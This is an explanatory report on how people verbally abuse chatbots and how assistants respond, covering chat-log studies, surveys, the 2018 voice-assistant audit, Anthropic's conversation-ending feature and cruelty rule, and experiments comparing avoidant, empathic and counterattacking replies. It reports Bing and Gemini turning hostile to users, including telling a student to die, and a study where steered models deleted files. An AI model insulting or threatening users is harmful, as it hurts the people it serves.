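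Survey results vary widely. In Germany, 6% of 1,005 respondents told the industry association Bitkom that they had insulted an AI bot, according to heise online's *Men insult AI bots*. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports that in a survey by Tidio, which sells chatbots, most respondents had sworn at one at least once. People may forget a passing insult or not want to admit it, and "sworn at" covers more than "insulted".

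### What chat logs show

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) provides the most careful academic count. It covers 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models, containing about 1.5 million user messages. The conversations took place between April and August 2023, mostly on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models.

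The researchers used two automatic detectors. One was a list of word patterns for insults, threats, swearing, sexual demands and several kinds of pressure, including "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. The other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, which labels text with categories such as harassment, hate and sexual content. Between them, the detectors flagged 4.96% of messages. The share fell to 3.00% when the researchers counted everything the word list flagged but only harassment and hate from the classifier.

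Many of these flags were false alarms. The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, check samples of flagged messages, and one researcher rechecked some of its judgements by hand. Only 11.5% of the messages flagged for swearing contained swearing that the user had aimed at the assistant. The rest included fiction, quotations and pasted text. The classifier did no better, because it often flagged requests for toxic jokes or stories. The table shows how these checks lower the estimate.

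| Flagged by | Messages | Share judged genuine | Estimated genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Harassment classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

The total is 0.90% of all user messages. About half of the genuine cases that the word list caught were jailbreaks, other pressure or sexual demands, so plain insults and threats were rarer. But both detectors missed some abuse. A researcher read 29 messages that neither had flagged and found mistreatment in four. That sample is far too small to give a rate, but it shows that the true figure could be well above 0.90%.

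Zeng and colleagues warn against applying their rates to ordinary use, because many people visit such a site to test the models' limits. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, is closer to ordinary use. But its analysis also relies on toxicity classifiers, which cannot measure how much of the toxic text users aimed at the chatbot.

### Errors and empty apologies

In Searchable's data, 52% of hostile messages came after the chatbot failed to follow instructions, gave a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the user. Another 8% came after it refused a request or lectured the user. 葉 (2026) reported these figures in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, a Taiwanese news article published the day after Anthropic's rule against sustained cruelty to its models took effect.

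The Arena conversations also suggest that frustration builds up. Among conversations with at least twelve user messages, the word list flagged swearing, insults, threats or hate in 0.53% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. Both percentages cover the same conversations, so calmer users leaving early cannot explain the rise.

*Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data* offers an explanation for abuse based on the study of human conversation. People expect a speaker who does something odd to account for it, and they punish one who does not. When the speaker is a machine and nobody is watching, they punish it with insults. On this view, an error provokes abuse only when the system carries on as if nothing had happened.

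In the Arena data, hostile messages followed 3.16% of apologies and 1.66% of other replies. The gap shrank but did not disappear when Zeng and colleagues controlled for refusals, reply length and earlier hostility from the user. In a checked sample, 57% of the genuine apologies only deflected the problem, so users may have been reacting to an apology that came without a fix. Errors could also have caused both the apologies and the hostility, which the analysis cannot rule out because it did not measure whether the previous answer was wrong. Models that apologised more often received less hostility overall, perhaps because they were better in other ways.

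### Human-like agents that make mistakes

Researchers who study abuse in the laboratory build errors into the chatbot to make people lose their temper. Brendel, Greve and colleagues (2020), in *‘You are an Idiot!’*, asked 169 people to book a tyre change within the next few days. The chatbot offered an appointment at 11 p.m. on a Sunday more than a year away. When the user declined, it asked for a preferred date, rejected it, and only then offered a sensible one.

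In two experiments published in 2023, Brendel and colleagues examined whether a human-like design changes how people react to errors. In the first, 175 people used either a human-like agent or a plainer one, neither of which made errors, and the researchers saw no increase in frustration or aggression. In the second, 201 people used agents that made a series of errors. Frustration with the errors led to aggression, and impulsive people were more likely to become aggressive when frustrated.

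When the agent seemed more human, this directly increased users' frustration with the errors, but it also made them more satisfied with the service, which reduced their frustration. Frustrated users were less likely to use highly offensive words towards a more human-like agent, which fits the "computers are social actors" idea.

A human-like design could increase or reduce frustration overall, because its effects work in opposite directions. The reasoning behind these effects also relies partly on self-reports. Users who are already frustrated may rate the service lower, in which case frustration would be reducing satisfaction rather than resulting from low satisfaction. The error-free and faulty agents also appeared in separate experiments, which makes the comparison between them weaker than one within a single experiment.

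A 2025 experiment found that people can also be kinder to a chatbot that fails if it seems human. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, 244 people labelled 20 pictures with a chatbot's help. The chatbot suggested the right label for the first 12 and the wrong one for the last eight. It then apologised, blamed poor cooling, dust and long working hours, and promised to do better. Some participants worked with "AI-Bot-002", which had a robot picture, and others with "Jamie", which had a human silhouette. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot expressed feelings such as sadness and self-blame, and whether it used emojis.

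Participants felt more sympathy for the chatbot when it expressed feelings (4.77 compared with 3.26 out of 7) and when it was called Jamie (4.34 compared with 3.71). They were also more willing to help a chatbot that expressed feelings, for example by correcting a wrong label (4.11 compared with 3.76 out of 5). The name and picture did not significantly affect their willingness to help.

The researchers also scored how much comfort people offered the chatbot, from 1 to 9. A score of 1 to 3 means the user ignored or denied the chatbot's feelings, and 4 to 6 means the user showed limited sympathy. The researchers reported the scores as logarithms. Converted back, a typical score was about 1.7 for the chatbot with no human-like features and 4.4 for the one with all three.

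This does not contradict Brendel and colleagues, because the experiment measured sympathy and help, not abuse. The situations also differed. Every version of the chatbot apologised and blamed its surroundings, and participants who had finished their task had little reason to stay angry. The experiment did not test how people treat a human-like chatbot that fails without explanation.

### Anger that people bring with them

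Some users are angry before the chatbot has done anything. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues) analysed 461,689 customer-service sessions from a European telecommunications company in 2016 and 2017. The chatbot had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a page listing its likes and dislikes. The researchers measured customers' anger by the share of angry words they used, and how much they treated the chatbot as human by how often they used its name. Angry customers who treated the chatbot as more human were less satisfied with it. *Humanizing Chatbots* (Hadi, 2019), a summary by one of the researchers, adds that among all other customers, those who treated it as more human were more satisfied.

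Other explanations for these data are possible. Customers rated only 7.5% of sessions, and an annoyed person may use a name to tell someone off. The researchers acknowledge that the chatbot may also have caused some of the anger.

Four experiments strengthen the case. Angry customers who dealt with a human-like chatbot were less satisfied with it, thought less of the company and were less willing to buy from the company than those who dealt with a plainer one. A human-like chatbot led people to expect more, and angry people reacted badly when it fell short. These effects disappeared when the researchers lowered people's expectations in advance. Human-likeness also did not harm opinions of the company when the chatbot solved the problem.

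Crolic and colleagues measured satisfaction, not insults, but their explanation could also account for part of what Brendel and colleagues found. If a name and a face lead people to expect a competent clerk, the same mistake disappoints them more. Current language models solve many more problems than a telephone company's chatbot did in 2016, so fewer users should be disappointed in this way, though those who are may have had even higher expectations.

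### Curiosity, anonymity and gender

Frustration with a chatbot's replies cannot explain abuse in a user's first message. In the Arena data, the word list flagged pressure such as jailbreaks in 1.14% of opening messages but 0.53% of second messages, which suggests that many people arrived with a prepared text to see what the model would do. The moderation classifier flagged between 0.20% and 7.03% of opening messages as harassment, depending on the model, but between 0.34% and 2.26% of messages sent after the model had replied. Models known for having few limits probably attract people who want to test them. A heavily abused chatbot therefore may not have provoked the abuse, though many of the flagged messages are probably again requests for toxic text.

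Some people seem to enjoy abusing chatbots. *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents* (De Angeli, 2009) describes an anonymous user who swore at the chatbot Jabberwacky. When Jabberwacky told the user not to be rude, the user insulted its mother. Jabberwacky then asked whether the user liked cake. The user steered the conversation into pornography, although the chatbot had made no sexual advances.

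De Angeli links such behaviour to disinhibition, the loosening of restraint that often comes with anonymity. In *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review for psychiatrists, Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2025) note that people may swear more when talking to chatbots than to other people. Another reason may be that many people don't think a chatbot can be hurt. When Talker Research surveyed 2,000 Americans, 27% agreed that it is fine to be rude to AI or shout at it because it has no feelings.

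Men are more likely than women to hold this view (34% compared with 20%), and they seem to act on it. In the Bitkom survey, 9% of men and 3% of women said they had insulted a bot. Searchable found that men used 33% more derogatory language than women.

The agent's apparent gender may matter too. According to De Angeli, sexual harassment appears frequent whenever an agent has a female body, and such agents may prompt people to act on stereotypes about women. This evidence comes largely from observing how people treated particular agents, which may have differed in more than gender. Giving the same script to a male and a female character would be a stronger test. The finding is also harder to apply to a text chatbot without a body or a name. Most users of the unnamed exam chatbot described earlier considered it genderless.

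### Does rudeness get better answers?

Some people may be rude to chatbots because they think it gets them better answers, and news articles disagree about whether it does. On 20 November 2026, Caddy (2026) wrote in *Stop swearing at ChatGPT* that rudeness could make a chatbot's answers worse. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez published *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*.

In Searchable's data, chatbots resolved 24% of problems when the user was insulting and 35% when the user was not. The insults may not have caused the failures, because people are more likely to swear about a problem that the chatbot keeps failing to solve.

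Experiments avoid this difficulty by asking the same question in different tones. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o five versions of 50 multiple-choice questions. It answered 80.8% of the very polite versions correctly and 84.8% of the very rude ones, a difference of about two questions. Their larger follow-up, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), used 570 questions. In one set of ten runs, accuracy was 88.7% for both polite and threatening prompts and 89.0% for rude ones. Tone had more effect on length, with answers to rude prompts about 12% shorter on average than answers to polite ones.

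Other tests found small effects in both directions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that models from OpenAI, Google and Meta usually did slightly better with neutral and very polite prompts than with very rude ones, but few of the differences were statistically significant. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when threatened, while the smaller Flash Lite did better with mildly polite or mildly rude prompts than with extremely rude ones.

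These models are no longer the newest, and an exam question is not much like a long conversation in which a user loses patience. Still, no experiment found a gain large enough to make insults useful. NEWStalk 870 advises users to skip both pleasantries and rudeness and tell the chatbot exactly what it got wrong.

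## How do commercial agents answer abuse?

Commercial agents have mostly avoided confronting abuse. In 2018, the leading voice assistants usually responded to sexual insults by staying silent or saying they didn't understand. Apple and Amazon rewrote some of their assistants' coy replies after critics objected. More recently, language-model chatbots from Microsoft and Google have turned hostile without anyone intending it. Anthropic's Claude can end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, and since 12 November 2026 Anthropic's rules have prohibited sustained and needless cruelty to its models.

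### The 2018 audit

Journalists were the first to test how voice assistants respond to abuse. For *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa* (Nextgov, 2017), an investigation for the news site Quartz, a reporter sent sexual remarks to Siri, Alexa, Google Home and Microsoft's Cortana. The assistants usually evaded the remarks, sometimes replied graciously or flirtatiously, and rarely told the user to stop. Google Home failed to understand most of the remarks.

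In 2018 Cercas Curry and Rieser, computer scientists at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, ran a larger test with prompts based on real abuse (*#MeToo*). They had entered a chatbot in a university competition and collected 360,000 conversations with American customers, about 4% of which contained sexually explicit messages. They condensed a random sample of those messages into 35 prompts, ranging from questions about the agent's gender to insults and demands for sex.

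The researchers put the prompts to the same four commercial assistants and, for comparison, to two groups of other chatbots. The rule-based group included Eliza, a program from the 1960s. The data-driven group had learned to reply from collections of human conversation. Six adult chatbots, built for sexual conversation, served as examples of what other agents should avoid. They sorted 689 replies by hand.

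| Group | Share of all replies | Kinds of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical | 40.5% | Garbled or irrelevant answers, no answer, search results, "I don't know" |
| Positive | about 33% | Answering as if the question were ordinary, joking, flirting |
| Negative | 26.1% | Polite or humorous refusal, changing the subject, evading the question, telling the user off, insulting the user back |

These totals don't represent Alexa or Siri well, because they include six adult chatbots. Flirting made up 22% of all replies, but most of it came from the adult chatbots. The data-driven chatbots produced most of the garbled and irrelevant answers. The commercial assistants' replies varied with the kind of prompt.

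| Kind of prompt | Example | Usual replies from the commercial assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality | "What is your gender?" | A direct answer, "I don't know" or an evasion, but Siri mostly told the user off |
| Sexual comment | "I love watching porn." | "I don't know", or often search results from Google's assistant and Cortana |
| Sexual insult | "You stupid bitch." | No answer or a failure to understand, but Siri mostly told the user off |
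| Sexual demand | "Will you have sex with me?" | Search results or "I don't know", with more polite refusals than for insults |

Most of these replies count as avoidance, but some may not have been deliberate. When an assistant stays silent after an insult, neither the user nor an outside auditor can tell whether its designers chose to ignore abuse or the assistant failed to process the sentence.

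Designers' intentions are also an unreliable guide to how agents answer abuse. Deborah Harrison, an editorial writer for Cortana, said the assistant would "get mad" at especially offensive users, according to the New Statesman. But in the audit, Cortana often answered sexual comments with search results.

The adult chatbots insulted users most often. Male characters produced most of these insults, many of them homophobic. Data-driven chatbots also swore at users, partly by repeating the users' own insults. To find out whether offensive training text was the cause, Cercas Curry and Rieser trained their own chatbot on 20,000 pairs of Reddit messages with the profanity filtered out. It still produced some replies that seemed flirtatious or aggressive. When they asked it about the size of its breasts, it answered, "How about you ask me?" Those words would be harmless in most conversations, so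 removing offensive words from the training text could not have prevented this suggestive reply.

The audit covered only sexual harassment, so it does not show how the assistants answered non-sexual insults such as "You useless idiot". Both people who sorted the replies were Western women of similar age. They agreed fairly well (0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but Cercas Curry and Rieser note that views of harassment vary with age, gender and culture.

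### UNESCO's criticism and the rewritten replies

In 2019 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, made these replies a political issue with a report titled *I'd Blush If I Could*, after Siri's former answer to users who called it a bitch. Most voice assistants had female voices, and UNESCO argued that their apologetic or flirtatious replies presented women as docile and tolerant of abuse. DIGIT, a technology news site, quotes UNESCO's complaint that companies let assistants answer abuse with "catch-me-if-you-can flirtation".

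UN News' *Are robots sexist?* reports that UNESCO blamed the shortage of women in the technical teams that build assistants. According to the New Statesman (2021), UNESCO recommended that companies hire more diverse teams, stop making assistants female by default and program them to discourage gender-based insults.

Some replies had already changed by then. Amazon had rewritten Alexa's answers to abusive language by January 2018, after a petition asked for sterner replies from Alexa and Siri. Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* reports that Apple dropped the "blush" line after the Quartz investigation. By April 2019, Siri answered the same insult with "I don't know how to respond to that". GearBrain reports that UNESCO still considered Siri as submissive as it had been at its launch in 2011.

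That verdict seems to conflict with the 2018 audit, in which Siri usually told users off for sexual insults. The wording of Siri's replies may explain why. Its other answers to the same insult included "Well, I never!" and "Now, now", according to The Independent's *Amazon Alexa and Siri accused of sexism*. One person could take "Now, now" as a reprimand and another as coy play-acting. If so, the two assessments disagree only about the tone of the replies, which was unclear.

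Rewording the replies alone may not solve the problem UNESCO described. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite Sheryl Brahnam's argument that several kinds of reply can reinforce a stereotype when the agent has a female persona. An agent that complies looks like a victim, one that retaliates looks like a "bitch", and one that doesn't notice the abuse looks innocent. This argument supports UNESCO's advice to stop making assistants female by default. A list of replies can show only what an assistant implies about women, but finding out whether the replies change how users treat women would take an experiment.

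### Language models and unplanned hostility

A language model can answer the same insult differently each time, so an auditor would have to repeat each insult many times, both at the start of a conversation and after a series of errors. The auditor would also have to repeat the tests for each new model. There seems to be no public audit of this kind for the current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

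Companies' published rules show how they want their models to behave, but not how often the models comply. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behaviour it wants from the model, Anthropic tells Claude to feel free to set boundaries openly when users insult it or subject it to sustained abuse. This leaves room for a calm reprimand, such as "I'd like to help, but not while you're calling me names," but does not instruct Claude to insult the user back.

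Chatbots have nevertheless been hostile to their users. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. In one widely shared conversation, a user asked when a new film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and, when the user corrected it, told them they had not been a good user. Other users reported threats and accusations from the chatbot. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model, and that it sometimes reflected the user's tone in ways the company had not intended. Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges and later relaxed the limit.

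In November 2024, Google's Gemini gave a harsher reply that had even less to do with what the user had said. A graduate student in Michigan was asking for help with homework about older adults when Gemini called him a burden on society and told him to die. Google said the reply broke its policies and that the company had acted to prevent similar ones.

The hostile replies from Bing and Gemini were not designed counterattacks. A designer who makes an agent counterattack decides when it should hit back and how far it may go, and can test the replies before release. The Bing and Gemini replies had no such limits, and the people who received them had not been abusive. An experiment in which an agent returns an insult therefore cannot show how people would react to unprovoked hostility.

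### Ending the conversation

*Alexa needs to shut down sexual harassment by shutting down*, a 2018 article on the technology news site The Next Web, suggested that Alexa should refuse to serve people who harass it.

Anthropic introduced a milder version of this idea on 15 August 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the feature is for "rare, extreme cases" in which a user is persistently harmful or abusive. By October 2026 it also covered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

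Claude is supposed to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. A single "You useless idiot" after a wrong answer should not be enough. Claude should never end the conversation if the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. This exception matters because a person in crisis may also be abusive, but it can work only if Claude recognises the danger.

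Ending a conversation interrupts the abuse, but the penalty for the user is small. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), the user can start a new chat.

Anthropic said it added the feature mainly out of concern for the possible welfare of its models. The company was highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake, so it was looking for inexpensive precautions in case Claude could be harmed. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model was averse to harm and showed apparent distress when users sought harmful content. The model also tended to end harmful conversations in simulations when it could.

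This evidence is more about dangerous requests than insults. The examples of harmful conversations in Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude AI now has the ability to end 'distressing' conversations* are requests for sexual content involving minors and for information that could enable large-scale violence or terrorism. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, so Claude might avoid those conversations whether or not it feels anything. These examples don't show how Claude responds to a user who only insults it.

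No one seems to have published ratings of how likable, intelligent or human-like people find an agent that has just ended a conversation with them. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, points out that Anthropic has not published how often Claude ends conversations. Outsiders therefore cannot check the company's statement that the vast majority of users will never experience this. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite a study in which disengaging helped a robot deal with aggressive people, but less aggression does not mean that people liked the robot more.

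Ratings would also be hard to collect from ordinary users, who may not stay to answer questions after a conversation ends. An experimenter could pay participants to finish a questionnaire, or could ask onlookers to rate the conversation, though participants and onlookers might well disagree.

### The 2026 rule against cruelty to Claude

Anthropic turned this restriction on abusive conversations into a general rule in its *2026 Usage Policy update*, published on 8 October 2026. The rule took effect on 12 November and prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the company's models. It is in a section on cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful conduct, which also covers bullying and the promotion of animal cruelty.

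Anthropic says the rule applies only in extreme cases, when users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. That is narrower than headlines about a ban on bullying chatbots suggest. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* lists exemptions including ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and model testing or research. For example, a programmer can swear at Claude for breaking some code, a novelist can have it write a scene in which a robot suffers, and a researcher can insult it to study the reply.

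Ending the conversation remains the main form of enforcement. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that the new wording does not explicitly mention banning users. However, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn people who may have broken any of its rules, or to limit, suspend or terminate their access. Anthropic could therefore ban users for cruelty, though it has given no sign that it plans to.

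The rule also covers developers and the customers of other companies' products that use Claude, but Anthropic describes the feature that enforces it, conversation ending, only for Claude.ai and Claude Code. A customer who torments a shop's Claude-based assistant could therefore break the rule with no risk of Claude ending the chat, unless the shop had built a similar feature.

Anthropic was less explicit about its reason for the rule than about its reason for the 2025 feature. The updated policy does not explicitly mention model welfare, according to the Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. Concern for Claude is still the most likely motive. According to SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026), the constitution lists conversation ending among the steps Anthropic has taken partly for Claude's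 wellbeing.

### The debate over the rule

Some critics think Claude has no welfare to protect. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had argued in an essay the month before that AI systems do not feel or suffer. He also thinks it is dangerous to give moral protections to a technology that may become much more capable than people, because a system that believes it has rights could be impossible to control. The A.V. Club, an entertainment site, made the first point in a lighter tone in *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*, which compares swearing at Claude to swearing at a broken toaster.

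Anthropic says nobody knows whether Claude can suffer. If there is a small chance that abuse harms the model, letting it leave a few extreme conversations is a precaution with little downside. This argument is weaker against Suleyman's worry about control, which concerns where such protections might lead. But the rule gives Claude very little power, since the user can open another chat immediately.

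Suleyman also argues that Anthropic's uncertainty reinforces itself. The company writes in the constitution that Claude's moral status is uncertain, trains Claude on the constitution, and then gets a model that behaves as though its status were uncertain. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked, put the probability that it was conscious at 15% to 20%. That figure may reflect what the model learned from Anthropic's documents and other human writing rather than any knowledge of its own condition. This circularity is a good reason to distrust what Claude says about itself, but it does not show that Claude is not conscious.

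Researchers can look for evidence inside a model instead. SmarterArticles describes *The Pain Axis*, a September 2026 paper by Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg, who studied 25 models whose internal workings can be inspected. They found a pattern of activity that responds to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering a user describes. When they strengthened this pattern, the models expressed worthlessness and became far more likely to delete files, including their own.

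The AI Torture Chamber project then strengthened the same pattern further, until small models produced sentences about drowning and being broken. The project caused an outcry shortly before Anthropic announced its rule. The rule would probably not have applied to it, because the project used no Anthropic models and the policy exempts research. These experiments suggest that models represent harm to themselves differently from harm to others. They cannot show that a model feels the harm, because a system could represent pain and write about it without experiencing any.

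Other critics warn that the rule encourages users to treat machines as though they had human feelings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026). Most people in the ten-country study rated GPT-4o as conscious before the rule existed, and an official ban on cruelty could strengthen that belief. Researchers could test this by telling some participants about the rule before they rate Claude.

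The rule may also be justified without relying on Claude's feelings. *Anthropic's Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI* (Harkness, 2026) cites Kant's view that people should not be cruel to animals because cruelty dulls their compassion for one another. By the same reasoning, someone who spends hours tormenting a chatbot may be forming a habit that affects how they treat people.

Cercas Curry and Rieser made a similar argument in 2018. They wrote that the wellbeing of chatbots was "not in question", but that companies should discourage abuse because behaviour towards machines can carry over to people. Their evidence included research on violent video games and reports of children learning bad manners from voice assistants. Neither directly shows that adults who insult Claude become crueller to other people. The argument also fits Anthropic's rule imperfectly, because the rule exempts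 ordinary frustration, which is probably a far more common habit than deliberate torment.

TechRadar's *Anthropic bans 'needless abusive or cruel behavior' towards Claude* reports a more practical theory, that Anthropic wants better training data. Anthropic may use some consumer conversations to improve later models, for example when users give permission. But it could exclude abusive conversations from training without banning them, so the theory does not explain why it needed a rule.

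The rule's boundary is also unclear, because whether cruelty is "needless" depends on its purpose, which may not be visible in the conversation. A tester who does not mention the test, a writer improvising a cruel character and a person who enjoys tormenting a chatbot could all type the same messages. Claude would have to guess which it was dealing with, and a wrong guess could cut off someone whose behaviour the policy allows.

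## Do counterattacking replies score as well as empathic ones?

Counterattacking replies probably don't score as well as empathic ones overall. In the experiments that compared them most directly, people judged an empathic agent the most capable and found a counterattacking agent's replies less appropriate, in both text and speech. Their other judgements of the counterattacking agent conflicted, so it may have done as well as the empathic one on some qualities. But the experiments were small, so they could have missed real differences.

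### The three response styles

In the experiments, Hyojin Chin and Mun Yong Yi of KAIST, a research university in South Korea, compared three ways of answering abuse. Avoidance means ignoring or deflecting the abuse, or declining to discuss it. An empathic reply acknowledges the user's feelings or expresses concern. A counterattacking reply returns the hostility, for example by insulting or blaming the user. The table shows invented replies to a user who says "You useless idiot" after a voice assistant sets an alarm for the wrong time.

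| Response style | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Avoidance | "Sorry, I don't know how to respond to that." |
| Empathy | "You sound frustrated. I'm sorry your day started so badly." |
| Counterattack | "You mumbled the time, so you're the idiot." |

None of these replies corrects the alarm. An agent could add a correction to any of them, and the user might care more about the correction than the style.

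Other researchers have used similar names for quite different replies. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) tested a "counter" reply on people who made offensive remarks to an Alexa chatbot. The reply, which began "That is a very suggestive thing to say" and then suggested changing the subject, was a calm reprimand rather than a counterattack. Its empathic reply sympathised with the user's wish to discuss something offensive ("If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't"), not with any frustration. The field test therefore cannot show how people would rate an agent that insults them back.

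### Anger, guilt and shame

Chin and Yi (2019), in *Should an agent be ignoring it?*, studied how an agent's reply affects the feelings of the person who abused it. They assigned each of 64 participants to use either insults, threats or swearing. Each participant talked to an avoiding, an empathic and a counterattacking agent in turn, and after each session reported how guilty, angry and ashamed they felt. Earlier research had found that emotions such as guilt and shame make people less aggressive.

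Participants felt less angry and more guilty with the empathic agent than with either of the others. The agent's style affected people's emotions regardless of the kind of abuse they used.

The evidence for the main effect is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't depend on the kind of abuse. All 64 people met all three agents, so the comparison of styles uses everyone's reactions. But only about 21 people used each kind of abuse. With groups that small, the researchers could easily have missed a difference between them, such as counterattacks angering people more after a threat than after an insult.

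These emotions also don't show what people thought of the agent. Someone might feel guilty after a kind reply and still find the agent cloying, or be angry with an agent they grudgingly consider clever.

### Ratings of the agents

Participants also rated the agents themselves, according to Chin's doctoral thesis, *Understanding how a conversational agent should respond to users' verbal abuse* (2020). The thesis describes a text experiment, apparently the one from 2019, with the same three styles and three kinds of abuse. It also describes a second experiment that largely repeated the first with spoken agents. Chin, Lebogang Wame Molefi and Yi published that experiment as *Empathy Is All You Need* (2020). Each of its 98 participants again used one kind of abuse and talked to all three agents in turn.

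The table combines the main findings of the two experiments.

| Measure | Empathic agent | Counterattacking agent | Avoiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's anger | Lowest | Higher than with the empathic agent | Higher than with the empathic agent |
| User's guilt | Highest | Lower than with the empathic agent | Lower than with the empathic agent |
| Appropriateness of the replies | Best | Worse than the empathic agent | Worst |
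| Capability of the agent | Best | Conflicting results | Worst |

The results for anger, guilt and appropriateness were consistent across text and speech, but the kind of abuse affected how ashamed people felt only when they spoke to the agent. Saying a threat aloud may feel different from typing one, but the experiments used different participants, which could also explain the difference.

Chin and colleagues, like Cercas Curry and Rieser before them, found that commercial assistants mostly relied on avoidance, the style of the poorly rated agent. Replacing avoidance with either empathy or counterattack might therefore improve some ratings, but that would not make the two equally good.

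The spoken experiment, published in 2020, probably deserves more weight than the 2019 study. Chin (2024) lists the 2020 study as a full paper, at a conference with an acceptance rate of about 24%, and the 2019 study under workshops and posters. The spoken experiment also had about 50% more participants. But the two experiments agree on the main points, so it matters little which one gets more weight.

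### What "conflicting" could mean

The counterattacking agent's results conflict, possibly because its ratings differed between scales, between the two media, or between people.

An average can hide a split between people. Suppose ten people rate two agents from 1 to 5. The first agent gets five 5s and five 1s, while the second gets ten 3s. Both average 3.0, but a company that chose the first agent would delight half its users and repel the other half.

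The published summaries of the KAIST experiments do not specify which scales the conflict involves. They mention likability and intelligence as examples of what people rated, but not human-likeness or tone clarity. They therefore do not support a claim that counterattacking replies tied with empathic ones on any of these four qualities.

Evidence from other settings suggests that counterattacking and empathic replies would most plausibly score about the same on human-likeness. In the exam-registration study, the scolding chatbot seemed almost as human-like as the empathetic one but much less likable. In a follow-up survey by Shippy and colleagues, a robot that swore after a mistake and one that used mild language both seemed more human-like than one that stayed silent. Neither study tested a counterattack, because the students had not abused the chatbot and the robot did not swear at anyone,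 but both show that harsh language need not make a machine seem less human.

A tie between counterattacking and empathic replies is less plausible on likability, since people who disliked being scolded by a chatbot would probably also dislike being insulted by one. A tie on intelligence would be weak evidence for counterattacks, because most changes of tone in ordinary conversation left that rating almost unchanged. Counterattacks could even score higher on tone clarity, since few users would be unsure what attitude "you're the idiot" expresses, though they could still hate the reply.

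### Different kinds of empathy

The comparison also depends on what the empathic agent says. Psychologists distinguish other-oriented empathy, which focuses on the other person's feelings, from self-oriented empathy, which focuses on one's own reaction to them. An other-oriented agent might say, "That sounds really frustrating for you," while a self-oriented one might say, "I feel terrible hearing how upset you are." These agents could leave different impressions even though both are empathic.

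*Voices that Care Differently* (Chin and Yi, 2022) compared the two kinds of reply in an experiment with 98 people. Each participant talked to both an other-oriented and a self-oriented voice agent. The agents had no facial expression for one group of participants, a fixed expression for another and a varying expression for the third.

The other-oriented agent drew the most positive responses overall. The kind of empathy affected both users' moral emotions and how capable they thought the agent was, regardless of its facial expressions. Participants said they valued the agent's words and voice more than its facial expressions. Text chatbots and smart speakers usually have no face, so this finding is encouraging for their designers, though text chatbots also lack a voice.

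About a third of the participants preferred the self-oriented agent, so the average advantage of other-oriented empathy doesn't reliably predict what any one user will like. This also means a counterattacking agent could score as well as an empathic one in one experiment and worse in another only because the second experiment used a better empathic script.

The 2022 experiment had no counterattacking agent, so it can't show whether counterattacking replies score as well as empathic ones. It does weaken the idea that any expression of feeling will score well. A designer would have to test a specific empathic reply as carefully as a hostile one.

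### Why "no significant difference" does not mean a tie

Researchers usually test whether two agents' ratings differ by computing a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. By convention, they call a result significant when p is below 0.05. A larger p-value means only that the experiment has not ruled out equality, and it may not have ruled out a substantial difference either.

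Suppose that 64 people rate an empathic and a counterattacking agent for likability from 1 to 5. All the numbers in this example are invented. The empathic agent scores 0.20 points higher on average, and the standard deviation of the individual differences, which measures how much they vary from person to person, is 1.2. The standard error, a measure of how far the average could be off by chance, is

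1.2 ÷ √64 = 0.15.

Dividing the average difference by the standard error gives a t-value of 0.20 ÷ 0.15 = 1.33 (p = 0.19), so the difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.10 to 0.50. The counterattacking agent could be anywhere from 0.10 points more likable than the empathic one to 0.50 points less likable.

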